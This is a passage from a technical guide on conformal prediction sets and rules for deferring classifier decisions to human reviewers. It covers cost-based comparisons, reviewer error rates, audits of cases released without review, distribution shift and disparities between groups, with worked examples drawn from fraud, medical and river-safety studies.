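Class-conditional conformal prediction did well in the chemical screening by Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, who subtract 0.5 from the score for each compound sent for a laboratory assay instead of being classified automatically. Their figures imply a gain of 1 for a correct classification and a loss of 5 for a wrong one. For 1,000 compounds from the smaller class, a classifier that never abstains scores −1,496, marginal sets −1,337 and class-conditional sets +220. Class-conditional sets also beat marginal sets across a wide range of costs.

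However, the score doesn't count the larger class, so assigning every compound to the smaller class would score +1,000. Sending every compound to the laboratory would score −500, which beats two of the three methods. The result shows that marginal sets abstain on the wrong compounds, but it can't show that conformal abstention beats a threshold tuned to the costs.

### What decides the winner

Conformal sets and tuned thresholds both apply cut-offs to the same score, so these tests mostly compare ways of choosing the cut-offs. In the passport study, the asymmetric rule was tuned to minimise cost, while the conformal rule used α = 0.10 for both classes. The results therefore depend largely on whether the cut-offs were tuned to cost. Any rule looks good against an untuned cut-off, as the 78.4% saving in the river test shows.

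Whether plain confidence is enough depends on how well calibrated the classifier's probabilities are. It was enough for the main river classifier, and not for the overconfident one or for the language models in the moderation test. In the river study, though, calibration error only loosely predicted whether the learned model would help (the correlation was 0.28 across the real classifiers). It is therefore better to try both plain confidence and the learned model than to rely on calibration error.

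**Class imbalance** hurts marginal sets, and it also changes how much the class-conditional fix helps. Suppose only 1% of passport checks were violations, and each strategy kept the same error and deferral rates within each class. Passing every photograph would then cost 100 per 1,000 checks, the class-conditional rule 95, and the logistic classifier and the asymmetric rule about 54 each. When violations are rare, nearly all deferred cases are compliant. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found a similar effect among language models that moderate content. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest cost when at most 5% of posts were harmful, and Qwen2.5-32B did in most other conditions.

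Comparing rules at different review rates can mislead in either direction. In an image segmentation test in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), one rule removed 4.6 points of error for each 1% of pixels reviewed, at a review rate of 12%. Another removed 3.2 points for each 1%, at a review rate of 25%. The first rule's apparent advantage might disappear if it also reviewed 25% of pixels, because any sensible rule removes the easiest errors first.

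In the worked batch, class-conditional sets at α = 0.10 and ranking by expected saving both cost 245 when they make 300 reviews each. The conformal rule therefore chose its 300 cases as well as any rule could, and its only fault was making 50 too few reviews. A confidence rule forced to make 300 reviews costs 270, because it reviews group E.

### How to run a fair comparison

1. **Use one classifier and the same labels.** Freeze the classifier and let every rule use the same labelled cases for tuning and calibration. Test on other cases. Keep all the images of one person, or all the days of one year, on the same side of the split.
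2. **Tune every rule to the same costs.** For the conformal rule, that means choosing a separate miscoverage level for each class, then setting the thresholds on fresh data.
3. **Include rules that need no reviewers.** These are the cost-based cut-off, clearing everything and flagging everything. Add reviewing everything as well. A method that loses to one of these isn't worth deploying at those costs.
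4. **Add up the whole bill.** Count misses, false alarms, reviews and reviewers' mistakes, over both classes. Do it for the unit that the system decides on, such as the photograph and not the criterion.
5. **Compare at several equal review limits.** *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) finds the best two thresholds within a review budget and then varies the budget, which gives a whole curve for each rule. Let a rule stop early if further reviews lose money. Then compare the rules again, each at its own best review rate.
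6. **Vary the costs and the share of positives.** Equal coverage is no substitute for this, because Zwart shows that two rules with the same coverage can each be the best choice at different costs.
7. **Hold every rule to the same promise.** If a regulator wants a limit on missed positives, apply it to the tuned thresholds too. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova suggest certifying them with conformal risk control on held-out data.

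Comparing review rules at a single target can also be misleading. *READY or Not* (2026) compares two rules for sending an AI agent's verdicts to review. One uses confidence alone, and the other also sends every "indeterminate" verdict. For each rule, the paper finds the smallest amount of review that reaches a given target. At a target of 0.80, the rule that also sends indeterminate verdicts needed more review than the confidence-only rule on 10 of 16 systems. At 0.85, it needed more on 6 of 15.

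The test also has to be large enough to detect a difference between the rules. In the passport study, two rules missed 3.9% and 4.8% of violations. If those were the true rates, a test would need roughly 900 violations to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference when the better rule misses only violations that the other also misses, and about 8,000 when their misses are unrelated. Each split in the study had about 850 violations, from only 55 people.

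## Measure what the reviewers add

Reviewers get some cases wrong, but most of the cost comparisons so far assume that they are always right. Sending a case to a reviewer lowers accuracy if the model would have done better on it.

### The accuracy that reviewers have to beat

Deferral changes nothing for the cases that the system still decides, so any change in accuracy comes from the deferred ones. Yu and colleagues prove a result that amounts to this:

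change in overall accuracy = share of cases deferred × (reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases − model's accuracy on deferred cases)

Review therefore breaks even when reviewers are as accurate as the model on the deferred cases. In the worked batch, a classifier that picks the likelier label is right on 93.7% of all cases but only 85.1% of the 350 cases in groups B, C and D. A reviewer who gets 90% of those 350 right raises overall accuracy to 95.4%, even though 90% is below the model's overall accuracy.

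A confidence rejector defers the cases where the model is least accurate, so the break-even falls below the model's overall accuracy. A cost rule may defer other cases, so its break-even can be higher than the model's overall accuracy. In the river study, the model was right on 93.05% of the deferred days and 92.7% of all days. If the model called a day safe, the rule still sent it to review at a 1% risk of error, so the model was right on many of the deferred days.

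Yu and colleagues tested the break-even reviewer accuracy with a simulated reviewer. Overall accuracy was 92.7% without review, 91.3% with a reviewer who was right 90% of the time, and 93.6% with one who was right 95% of the time. The measured break-even therefore lies between 90% and 95%, consistent with the predicted 93%. This agreement was almost guaranteed, because the simulated reviewer errs at random at a fixed rate, exactly as the formula assumes. The test confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show whether the formula holds for human reviewers.

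### Better accuracy can still cost more

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) objects to judging decisions by accuracy because accuracy ignores the different costs of different errors. The worked batch shows how much judging by accuracy can differ from judging by expected cost. For each group, the highest reviewer error rate at which review is still worth its cost is the expected saving with a perfect reviewer, divided by p × C_FN + (1 − p) × C_FP.

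| Group | Model's accuracy, picking the likelier label | Reviewer accuracy needed to lower cost |
|---|---|---|
| B | 94% | 93.5% |
| C | 80% | 89.3% |
| D | 60% | 97.8% |

In group D, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time is much more accurate than the model, but sending cases to that reviewer costs more than flagging them automatically, because automatic flagging avoids the costly misses.

The river study also tested a reviewer who was right only 70% of the time. A rule designed for perfect reviewers deferred 44.0% of days and cost 1.994 a day. A rule based on the reviewer's true accuracy deferred 36.8% and cost 1.563 a day, but overall accuracy was still only 84.2%, well below the 92.7% without review.

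Neither rule was worth using, since the automatic cost-based cut-off had a cost of 0.596 without any reviewers. The deferral rules compare a review only with the classifier's own prediction, which uses a cut-off of 0.5. For a day with a 40% chance of being too warm, that prediction is "safe" and has an expected cost of 40. A review by the 70% reviewer has a lower expected cost, 13.5, but flagging the day automatically costs only 1.8. A review by this reviewer beats the best automatic decision only when the chance of the day being too warm is between 2.7% and 3.4%.

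### Why one error rate is not enough

The simulated reviewer is equally accurate on every case, unlike real people. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, found that people working without help did worse on cases for which the model produced larger prediction sets. A set-size rule defers these cases, so a reviewer's accuracy on a random sample of all cases probably overestimates their accuracy on the deferred ones.

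Suppose reviewers get 2% of cases wrong in groups A and E and 8% in B, C and D. On a random sample of the whole batch, their error rate is 4.1%, and at that rate deferring B, C and D would lower the expected cost by 21. At the true rate of 8% for those three groups, deferring them raises it by 10.

The model and people only partly agree on which cases are hard, though. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, only about a third of the prediction sets for tissue images exactly matched the set of labels that experts had given. Exact matching is a strict test, but the result is another reason to measure reviewers on the deferred cases themselves.

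A single rate also doesn't show which class the errors fall on. A reviewer who clears everything in group B without looking finds no positives, so the 200 reviews cost 100 and bring no benefit. Yet this reviewer is 94% accurate, above the 93.5% in the table.

Error rates may also rise with workload. Simulated reviewers don't tire, and the human experiments described below used short sessions, averaging at most about 70 answers per person, so neither can show how accuracy changes over a full shift.

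A small rise in the reviewers' error rate could cancel the benefit of extra reviews. If reviewers get 3% of cases wrong when they see only the 100 cases in group C, reviewing those cases saves 21.6. Adding the 200 cases in B increases the saving only if the error rate over all 300 reviews stays below about 4.8%. At 5%, reviewing both groups saves less than reviewing C alone, because the extra reviews also make the reviews of C less accurate. Ranking cases by expected saving doesn't account for this effect.

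### Showing reviewers the prediction set

A system can show reviewers the prediction set along with the case. With two classes, this adds almost nothing, because the set for a deferred case holds either both labels or none, and the reviewer already knows the system deferred it. The experiments therefore use tasks with more labels or actions.

Cresswell and colleagues ran a preregistered randomised trial with 450 paid participants. Each participant named objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in Reddit comments, or classified names in Wikipedia sentences. For each task, 50 participants had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal set with the same coverage as the three labels.

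Accuracy was higher with conformal sets than with three labels on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. When the researchers enlarged the conformal sets for that task from an average of 2.49 labels to 2.77, accuracy fell to 56.9%. Conformal sets had no consistent effect on speed.

However, the sets helped most when they held a single label, and the conformal abstention rule wouldn't send those cases to a person. The model alone also beat people with conformal sets on two of the three tasks, including the emotion task, where it was right 67.2% of the time. On the third task, which used photographs, even the group without help beat the model.

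Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, also report that prediction sets helped people, but very large ones did not. To avoid these, they defer some cases to the expert and show sets for the rest. Cresswell and colleagues point out that the experimenters hand-picked the images in this study, so the coverage guarantee no longer applied.

### Making people choose from the set

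In 2023, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter use of sets, in which the expert must choose a label from the set, but they tested it only on simulated experts. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, then tested it on 2,751 people, who made 194,407 predictions about images in 16 categories. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier alone was right 84.8% of the time. One version of the system required people to choose from the set, and the other let them pick "Other" and name a label outside it.

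People were more accurate when they had to choose from the set, across all the α values that did well. However, their answer is always wrong when the set omits the true label. A smaller α makes this rarer but gives people more labels to choose from. The method searches for the α at which people are most accurate, regardless of coverage.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez speed up the search by assuming that someone who picks the right label from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set containing that label. One answer then gives information about many values of α. They can't test the assumption directly, but people were more accurate with smaller sets on all but the easiest images.

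With two classes, requiring people to choose from the prediction set is the same as the conformal abstention rule, because the system decides when the set has one label and the person decides when it has both. The result suggests that letting reviewers overrule the system's single labels may do more harm than good, although the experiment had 16 categories and no expert participants.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a game in which players stop a wildfire from spreading. The 1,600 participants could put out only the burning tiles that an AI agent ranked close to its best choice. At the best setting, they scored 29.65% higher than people playing alone and 2.31% higher than the AI. The sets of allowed tiles come from the agent's scores and carry no coverage guarantee. The researchers chose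 the best setting from the same games, so the small lead over the AI may be partly luck.

### What a set leaves out

Hullman and colleagues argue that it's unclear, even in theory, how people should use a conformal set. A set doesn't show which of its labels is likelier. Coverage is only an average, so a 90% guarantee doesn't mean that a given set has a 90% chance of containing the true label. Without further information, someone who wants the lowest expected cost has no single best way to choose from a set.

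A calibrated probability doesn't have this problem if the reviewer knows nothing that the model doesn't. In the worked batch at α = 0.10, cases in groups B and C both get the set {0, 1}, but their probabilities are 0.06 and 0.20. A reviewer who sees only the set can't tell the two groups apart.

Cresswell and colleagues hid the model's scores from everyone, so they didn't test this. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) did, by randomly assigning 600 people to see no prediction, the model's top label with its score, its top ten labels with their scores, or a conformal set. Each person labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels.

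On easy images, people did at least as well with the scored labels as with the sets. The sets helped on images artificially distorted with blur, snow or frost, especially when the sets were small. On the hardest of these images, the model's top label was almost always wrong, but the sets still contained the true label nine times in ten.

Hullman and colleagues also separate reviewers who have extra information from those who don't. If a reviewer has only the information the model has, a well-trained model usually does better on average, and automation should give the best decisions. Cresswell and colleagues' two text tasks are consistent with this, since people and the model had the same material and the model alone did better. Their results on photographs don't fit, but the model had not been trained for that task. A fraud analyst can get extra information by phoning the customer. That call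 may be most of what the review adds, and the analyst should then depart from the model's probability, which doesn't reflect what the call revealed.

### Estimate the error rates and recompute the band

Yu and colleagues recommend estimating reviewer accuracy from audited decisions. It takes these steps:

1. **Sample deferred cases at random**, from every reviewer and every part of the shift. Record the model's probability, the reviewer's decision and how many cases the reviewer had already handled that day.
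2. **Find the true label independently of the reviewer's decision.** For a cleared transfer, this could be a later fraud claim, and for a blocked one, a check with the customer. Otherwise, use a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's verdict.
3. **Calculate two error rates.** Let e₁ be the share of positives that reviewers clear and e₀ the share of negatives that they flag. If you audit every flagged case but only one in five cleared cases, count each audited cleared case five times.
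4. **Recompute the band** with both rates:
   - lower edge: (C_rev + e₀ × C_FP) / ((1 − e₁) × C_FN + e₀ × C_FP)
   - upper edge: 1 − (C_rev + e₁ × C_FN) / ((1 − e₀) × C_FP + e₁ × C_FN)
5. **Audit again after the band changes**, because the reviewers now see different cases.

Suppose the audit of the worked batch gives e₁ = 10% and e₀ = 2%. The band then runs from 0.058 to 0.24, so the system should defer B and C, which saves about 13. Reviewers are wrong on 2.9% of those 300 cases, and using that single rate for both classes would predict a saving of 33.

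The miss rate, e₁, is harder to estimate because deferred positives are scarce. Estimating a rate of 10% to within five percentage points takes about 140 audited positives, which requires about 1,300 deferred cases from groups B and C. This precision matters because the system should defer both groups if the miss rate is 5% and neither if it is 15%.

While the audits accumulate, deferring both groups is safer. It loses about 3 on the batch if the miss rate is 15%, whereas deferring neither gives up a saving of about 29 if the rate is 5%.

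## Audit the cases released without review

A system can meet its coverage target and send few cases to review while clearing many positives, which a team that tracks only coverage and the review rate would miss. In the worked batch, marginal sets at α = 0.10 contain the true label for 90.7% of cases, and the system defers only the 50 cases in group D, but it clears 38 of the 103 positives without review.

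### How many positives marginal coverage can lose

The earlier figure of 56% coverage for the positives is the worst case. At α = 0.10, the prediction sets may leave out the true label for 100 of every 1,000 patients, and all 100 could be among the 228 positives.

The general bound follows in one step. Let π be the share of positives and c the coverage among them. Coverage among negatives can't exceed 1, so

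1 − α ≤ π × c + (1 − π) × 1

and therefore c ≥ 1 − α/π. In the worked batch, where 10.3% of cases are positive, the bound is just under 3%. To guarantee 90% coverage of the positives with a single threshold, a team would have to set α at a tenth of their share, which is 2.3% for these patients and 1% for the batch.

### The lung-cancer audit

Li and colleagues found a case very close to this worst case. They audited models that predict whether a patient with non-small-cell lung cancer will die within two years. The models were trained on 420 patients, of whom 59.8% died in that time. For the audit, Li and colleagues used a second public cohort of 211 patients. They dropped 67 with incomplete data and 21 whose follow-up ended too early, which left 123 patients and 28 deaths (22.8%).

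To adjust for the lower death rate, they shifted the log-odds of every score by the same constant, chosen to make the average score match the observed rate. In each of 200 random splits, they used 31 patients to fit this correction, another 31 to set the conformal thresholds and the remaining 61 to measure the results.

These are the results at α = 0.10 for the model that uses clinical data:

| Rule | Patients reviewed | Share of deaths released | Death rate among released patients |
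|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal sets, uncorrected scores | 100% | 0% | none released |
| Marginal sets, corrected scores | 42.5% | 39.0% | 14.8% |
| Class-conditional sets | 95.6% | 1.7% | 7.6% |

The correction appears to cut reviews by more than half while lowering marginal coverage only from 91.7% to 91.0%. But the system released 39% of the patients who died. These released patients make up 8.9% of the cohort (39.0% of the 22.8% who died), and the prediction sets missed the true outcome for 9.0% of all patients, so almost every miss was a death. In one split in 20, the system released at least 77% of the patients who died.

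Under the cost rule, releasing patients with a death rate of 14.8% is justified only if a missed death costs less than about seven times as much as a review.

The correction is only part of the problem. With a second model, built on features of the scans, marginal sets released 41% of the deaths without review, with or without the correction. Both models also rank patients weakly. The clinical model rates a patient who died as riskier than one who survived 69% of the time, and the scan model does so 62% of the time.

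Class-conditional sets released few deaths because they released few patients. With 31 calibration patients, most splits had fewer than the nine deaths that a finite threshold requires. Li and colleagues calculate how many calibration patients would avoid this:

| Accepted chance of too few deaths | Patients needed, if drawn from a large population | Patients needed, if drawn from the 123 |
|---|---|---|
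| 50% | 38 | 38 |
| 25% | 46 | 45 |
| 10% | 55 | 51 |
| 5% | 60 | 54 |
| 1% | 72 | 61 |

Even with 61 calibration patients, the rule reviewed 85% of patients and released without review 6.6% of those who died. That allocation leaves only 31 patients, about seven of whom died, to measure the result. All the splits reuse the same 28 deaths, so the percentages may not carry over to another hospital, but the bound does because it is arithmetic.

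### Count flags as work

The review rates in the audit include flagged patients. Counting only deferrals would let a system cut its apparent workload by flagging more.

With class-conditional sets at α = 0.10, the worked batch has 300 deferred cases and 100 flagged ones. If a person checks every flag, 400 cases need review. At 200 arrivals an hour, that is 80 reviews an hour instead of 60, and the six reviewers in the queue example would fall behind by eight cases every hour. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the batch would cost 260 instead of 245.

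If a person must review every flag, the system can only clear a case or send it to review. The cost rule then has a single cut-off, C_rev / C_FN, and the only benefit of separating flags from deferrals is that flags can go to the front of the queue. A bank that blocks transfers automatically doesn't have to review its flags, but it should still count the time its staff spend on calls from customers whose payments it blocked.

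### What reweighting can repair

After deployment, new cases may stop resembling the calibration cases. Whether a team can then restore coverage without new labels depends on what has changed. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines when this is possible.

**Only the share of positives changes.** Class-conditional thresholds remain valid because the scores within each class keep the same distribution, but the probabilities are no longer calibrated. If the number of positives in the worked batch doubled to 206 in 1,000, the probability of a positive in group D would rise from 0.40 to 0.60, and the system should flag group D instead of sending it to review. A team that knows the new share can correct the probabilities by multiplying each case's odds by the ratio of the new overall odds of a positive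 to the old, here 2.26.

If the mix of cases changes but cases with the same features are as likely to be positive as before, a team can give more weight to calibration cases of the kinds that have become more common. This restores marginal coverage when the weights are known, but in practice the team has to estimate them.

**The link between features and labels changes.** Reweighting can't fix this in general. Suppose transfers to newly opened accounts have always been honest, and then a gang starts making some of them in place of honest customers. The bank sees the same number of the same kinds of transfer, so its unlabelled data look identical, but it now needs a different threshold. Han and colleagues prove that any rule that uses no new labels and covers every class in both situations must produce needlessly large sets in one of them, however much unlabelled data it has.

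Assuming the wrong kind of change can be dangerous. Li and colleagues also tried a conformal method that assumes only the death rate has changed. With the scan model, it sent 8% of patients to review and released 84.5% of those who died.

When new labels are necessary, nine per class are enough for an average guarantee at α = 0.10, but a more certain guarantee requires more. The method of Han and colleagues gives 90% confidence that both classes reach their coverage at once, and it needs at least 36 labelled cases in each class to set a finite threshold.

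*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a small labelled sample from the current population without retraining the old classifier. Half of the sample trains a second model to predict when the old classifier is wrong. With two classes, that model's output converts into a class probability. For example, if the old classifier predicts fraud and the second model gives that prediction a 70% chance of being right, the new fraud probability is 0.70. The other half sets the conformal threshold. In the river test, recalibrating the confidence with the same labels did about as well as a learned model of errors, so recalibration, which is simpler, is worth trying first.

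### Adaptive methods need labels that deferral doesn't supply

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the miscoverage level as cases arrive. After each case, the method sets

next α = current α + γ × (target α − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the set left out the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With a target of 0.10 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.009 and makes the next sets larger, while a hit raises it by 0.001. Over long periods, the share of misses reaches the target however the data change.

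This is again an average, over both time and classes, so the method can make up for a week of missed frauds by being too cautious a month later. Where fraud is rare, it can meet its target while missing every fraud. A team could run a separate adjustment for each class, but the one for frauds would change only when the team learns of a fraud.

The harder problem is that the method needs the true label of every case. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that methods of this type typically assume these labels are available. A system that defers gets labels mainly for the cases its reviewers see, and those labels are misleading because a case with both labels in its set can never be a miss, so each such review raises α. In the worked batch, about 80 reviews would raise α from 0.10 to 0.18, the level at which class-conditional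 sets defer no cases, and the system would then receive no more labels. Treating every cleared case as correct until someone complains would also raise α.

Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, assume that the system never learns the outcome of its own decisions. For each case, it chooses at random whether to issue a prediction set or ask for the label. Each label shows which thresholds would have covered that case, so the system can update how much it favors each one. It weights each label by 1 divided by the probability of asking, to make up for the cases it didn't ask about.

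In their test, a classifier sorted prompts to a language model into one safe class and 13 risk classes. Its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 59.1% when people had rewritten the prompts to evade detection. The method used about 5% of the labels and kept its coverage above the guaranteed level. Adaptive conformal inference, which used every label, produced slightly smaller sets at the same coverage.

The guaranteed level was low. With the 8,584 ordinary prompts and 32 candidate thresholds, the formula guarantees a level 23 percentage points below the one the user sets. Over a million cases, the shortfall drops to about five points, and the method would require 10,000 labels. The guarantee covers all classes together. It also assumes that nobody changes the cases in response to the system's decisions, but fraudsters do.

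### Pay for the audit out of the review budget

The team therefore has to send a random sample of automated cases to a person. In the worked batch with unlimited reviews, the system clears group A, which is the right decision if fewer than 5% of those cases are positive. If the team audits 59 cases from the group and finds no positives, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. But the true rate is 1%, so about 45% of such samples would contain at least one positive and fail the audit. If the team audits 124 cases, it can allow up to two positives at the same confidence, and a sample would pass 87% of the time.

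Auditing a case costs 0.40 more than clearing it, so the 124 audits cost about 50, nearly as much as the 55 that reviews save on one batch. Spread over ten batches, the audit adds about 5 to the cost of each. If the reviewers can take only 100 cases, auditing a case from group A also displaces a case from group C whose review would have saved 0.30, which brings the total cost to 0.70. If a team leaves audits out of its budget, they will either not happen or displace the most valuable reviews.

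The audit can sample cases at different rates. A team could audit one in ten of the cleared cases near the cut-off and one in a hundred of the rest, then count each positive as ten or a hundred, respectively. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) develops such a policy for choosing which cases to label within a fixed label budget, with a risk guarantee that stays valid at every point in time. In the paper's tests, the policy needed fewer labels than simple sampling rules.

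Random sampling won't find positives as rare as frauds on Pix, so the bank has to rely on customers' claims, although these arrive late and some victims never file one. Its random checks are better used on the transfers it blocks, which produce no claims. A hospital that predicts two-year survival eventually learns the outcomes of patients whose cases it released without review, but by then the results measure the system as it was two years earlier.

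Each time the team uses audited cases to reset the thresholds, it needs to audit new cases to check the new thresholds. It also needs a fresh sample whenever the system moves to a new site, as the river classifier's errors at new stations show.

### Who gets deferred

An audit with good overall results can hide harm to one group of people. In the peer-reviewed study *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested rules that defer the cases a model is least confident about, using five datasets of images and text. Deferring more cases always raised average accuracy, but it helped the groups with the lowest accuracy less, and sometimes hurt them. On pairs of sentences, deferring half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On photographs of faces, the worst group's accuracy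 fell as the system deferred more, because the model was most confident where it was wrong.

In one of the datasets, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, and a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does worst on patients who have the fluid but no tube or other device, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed. A confidence rejector may not send these patients to a doctor, because the model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Deferral helped all groups when Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate for every group, but this requires knowing each person's group during training.

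Setting a separate conformal threshold for each group of people equalises coverage, but it can widen gaps in set size and in how much the sets help. In the peer-reviewed *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran randomised trials with 600 participants on three tasks. Harder groups needed larger sets to reach the same coverage, and larger sets helped participants less. On photographs grouped by the age of the person shown, group-specific thresholds increased the largest gap in average set size between groups from 0.75 labels to 3.16. In all three tasks, they made the benefit of the sets more unequal than a single threshold did. The paper recommends equalising set size, or the share of sets with one label, across groups.

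With two classes and no empty sets, equalising either of these means equalising deferral rates. Tasar (2025), in *The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off*, measured deferral rates on six public datasets, with simulated reviewers. Group-specific thresholds widened the deferral gap on all six. On an income dataset, the coverage gap between men and women shrank from 5.0 to 1.2 points, while the deferral gap grew from 5.1 to 12.9 points. On German credit data, the system deferred 39.1% of one sex and 14.4% of the other, though that test set has only 200 people. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its headline averages don't match the rows of its table, so the results for individual datasets are better evidence.

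A higher deferral rate can burden a group or protect it. A deferred loan applicant may wait for days and lose an offer, while a deferred patient gets a doctor's attention. If reviewers are less accurate for the group they see more often, deferral adds errors for that group, and if they run out of time, that group waits longest or gets the default decision most often. Equal deferral rates aren't a good target in themselves, because one group may have more cases worth reviewing. The audit should compare how often each group suffers a missed positive, a false alarm or a long wait.

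### Quantities to report

- The share of positives that the system cleared without review, with a confidence interval.
- The share of positives among the cleared cases, next to C_rev / C_FN.
- Coverage for each class, with the number of calibration cases in that class.
- The total human workload, split into deferrals, flags that need a person, and audits.
- The number of automated cases audited, how the team chose them, and when.
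- The total expected decision cost, including reviewers' errors and audits.
- Missed positives, false alarms, deferral rates and waiting times for each group of people.
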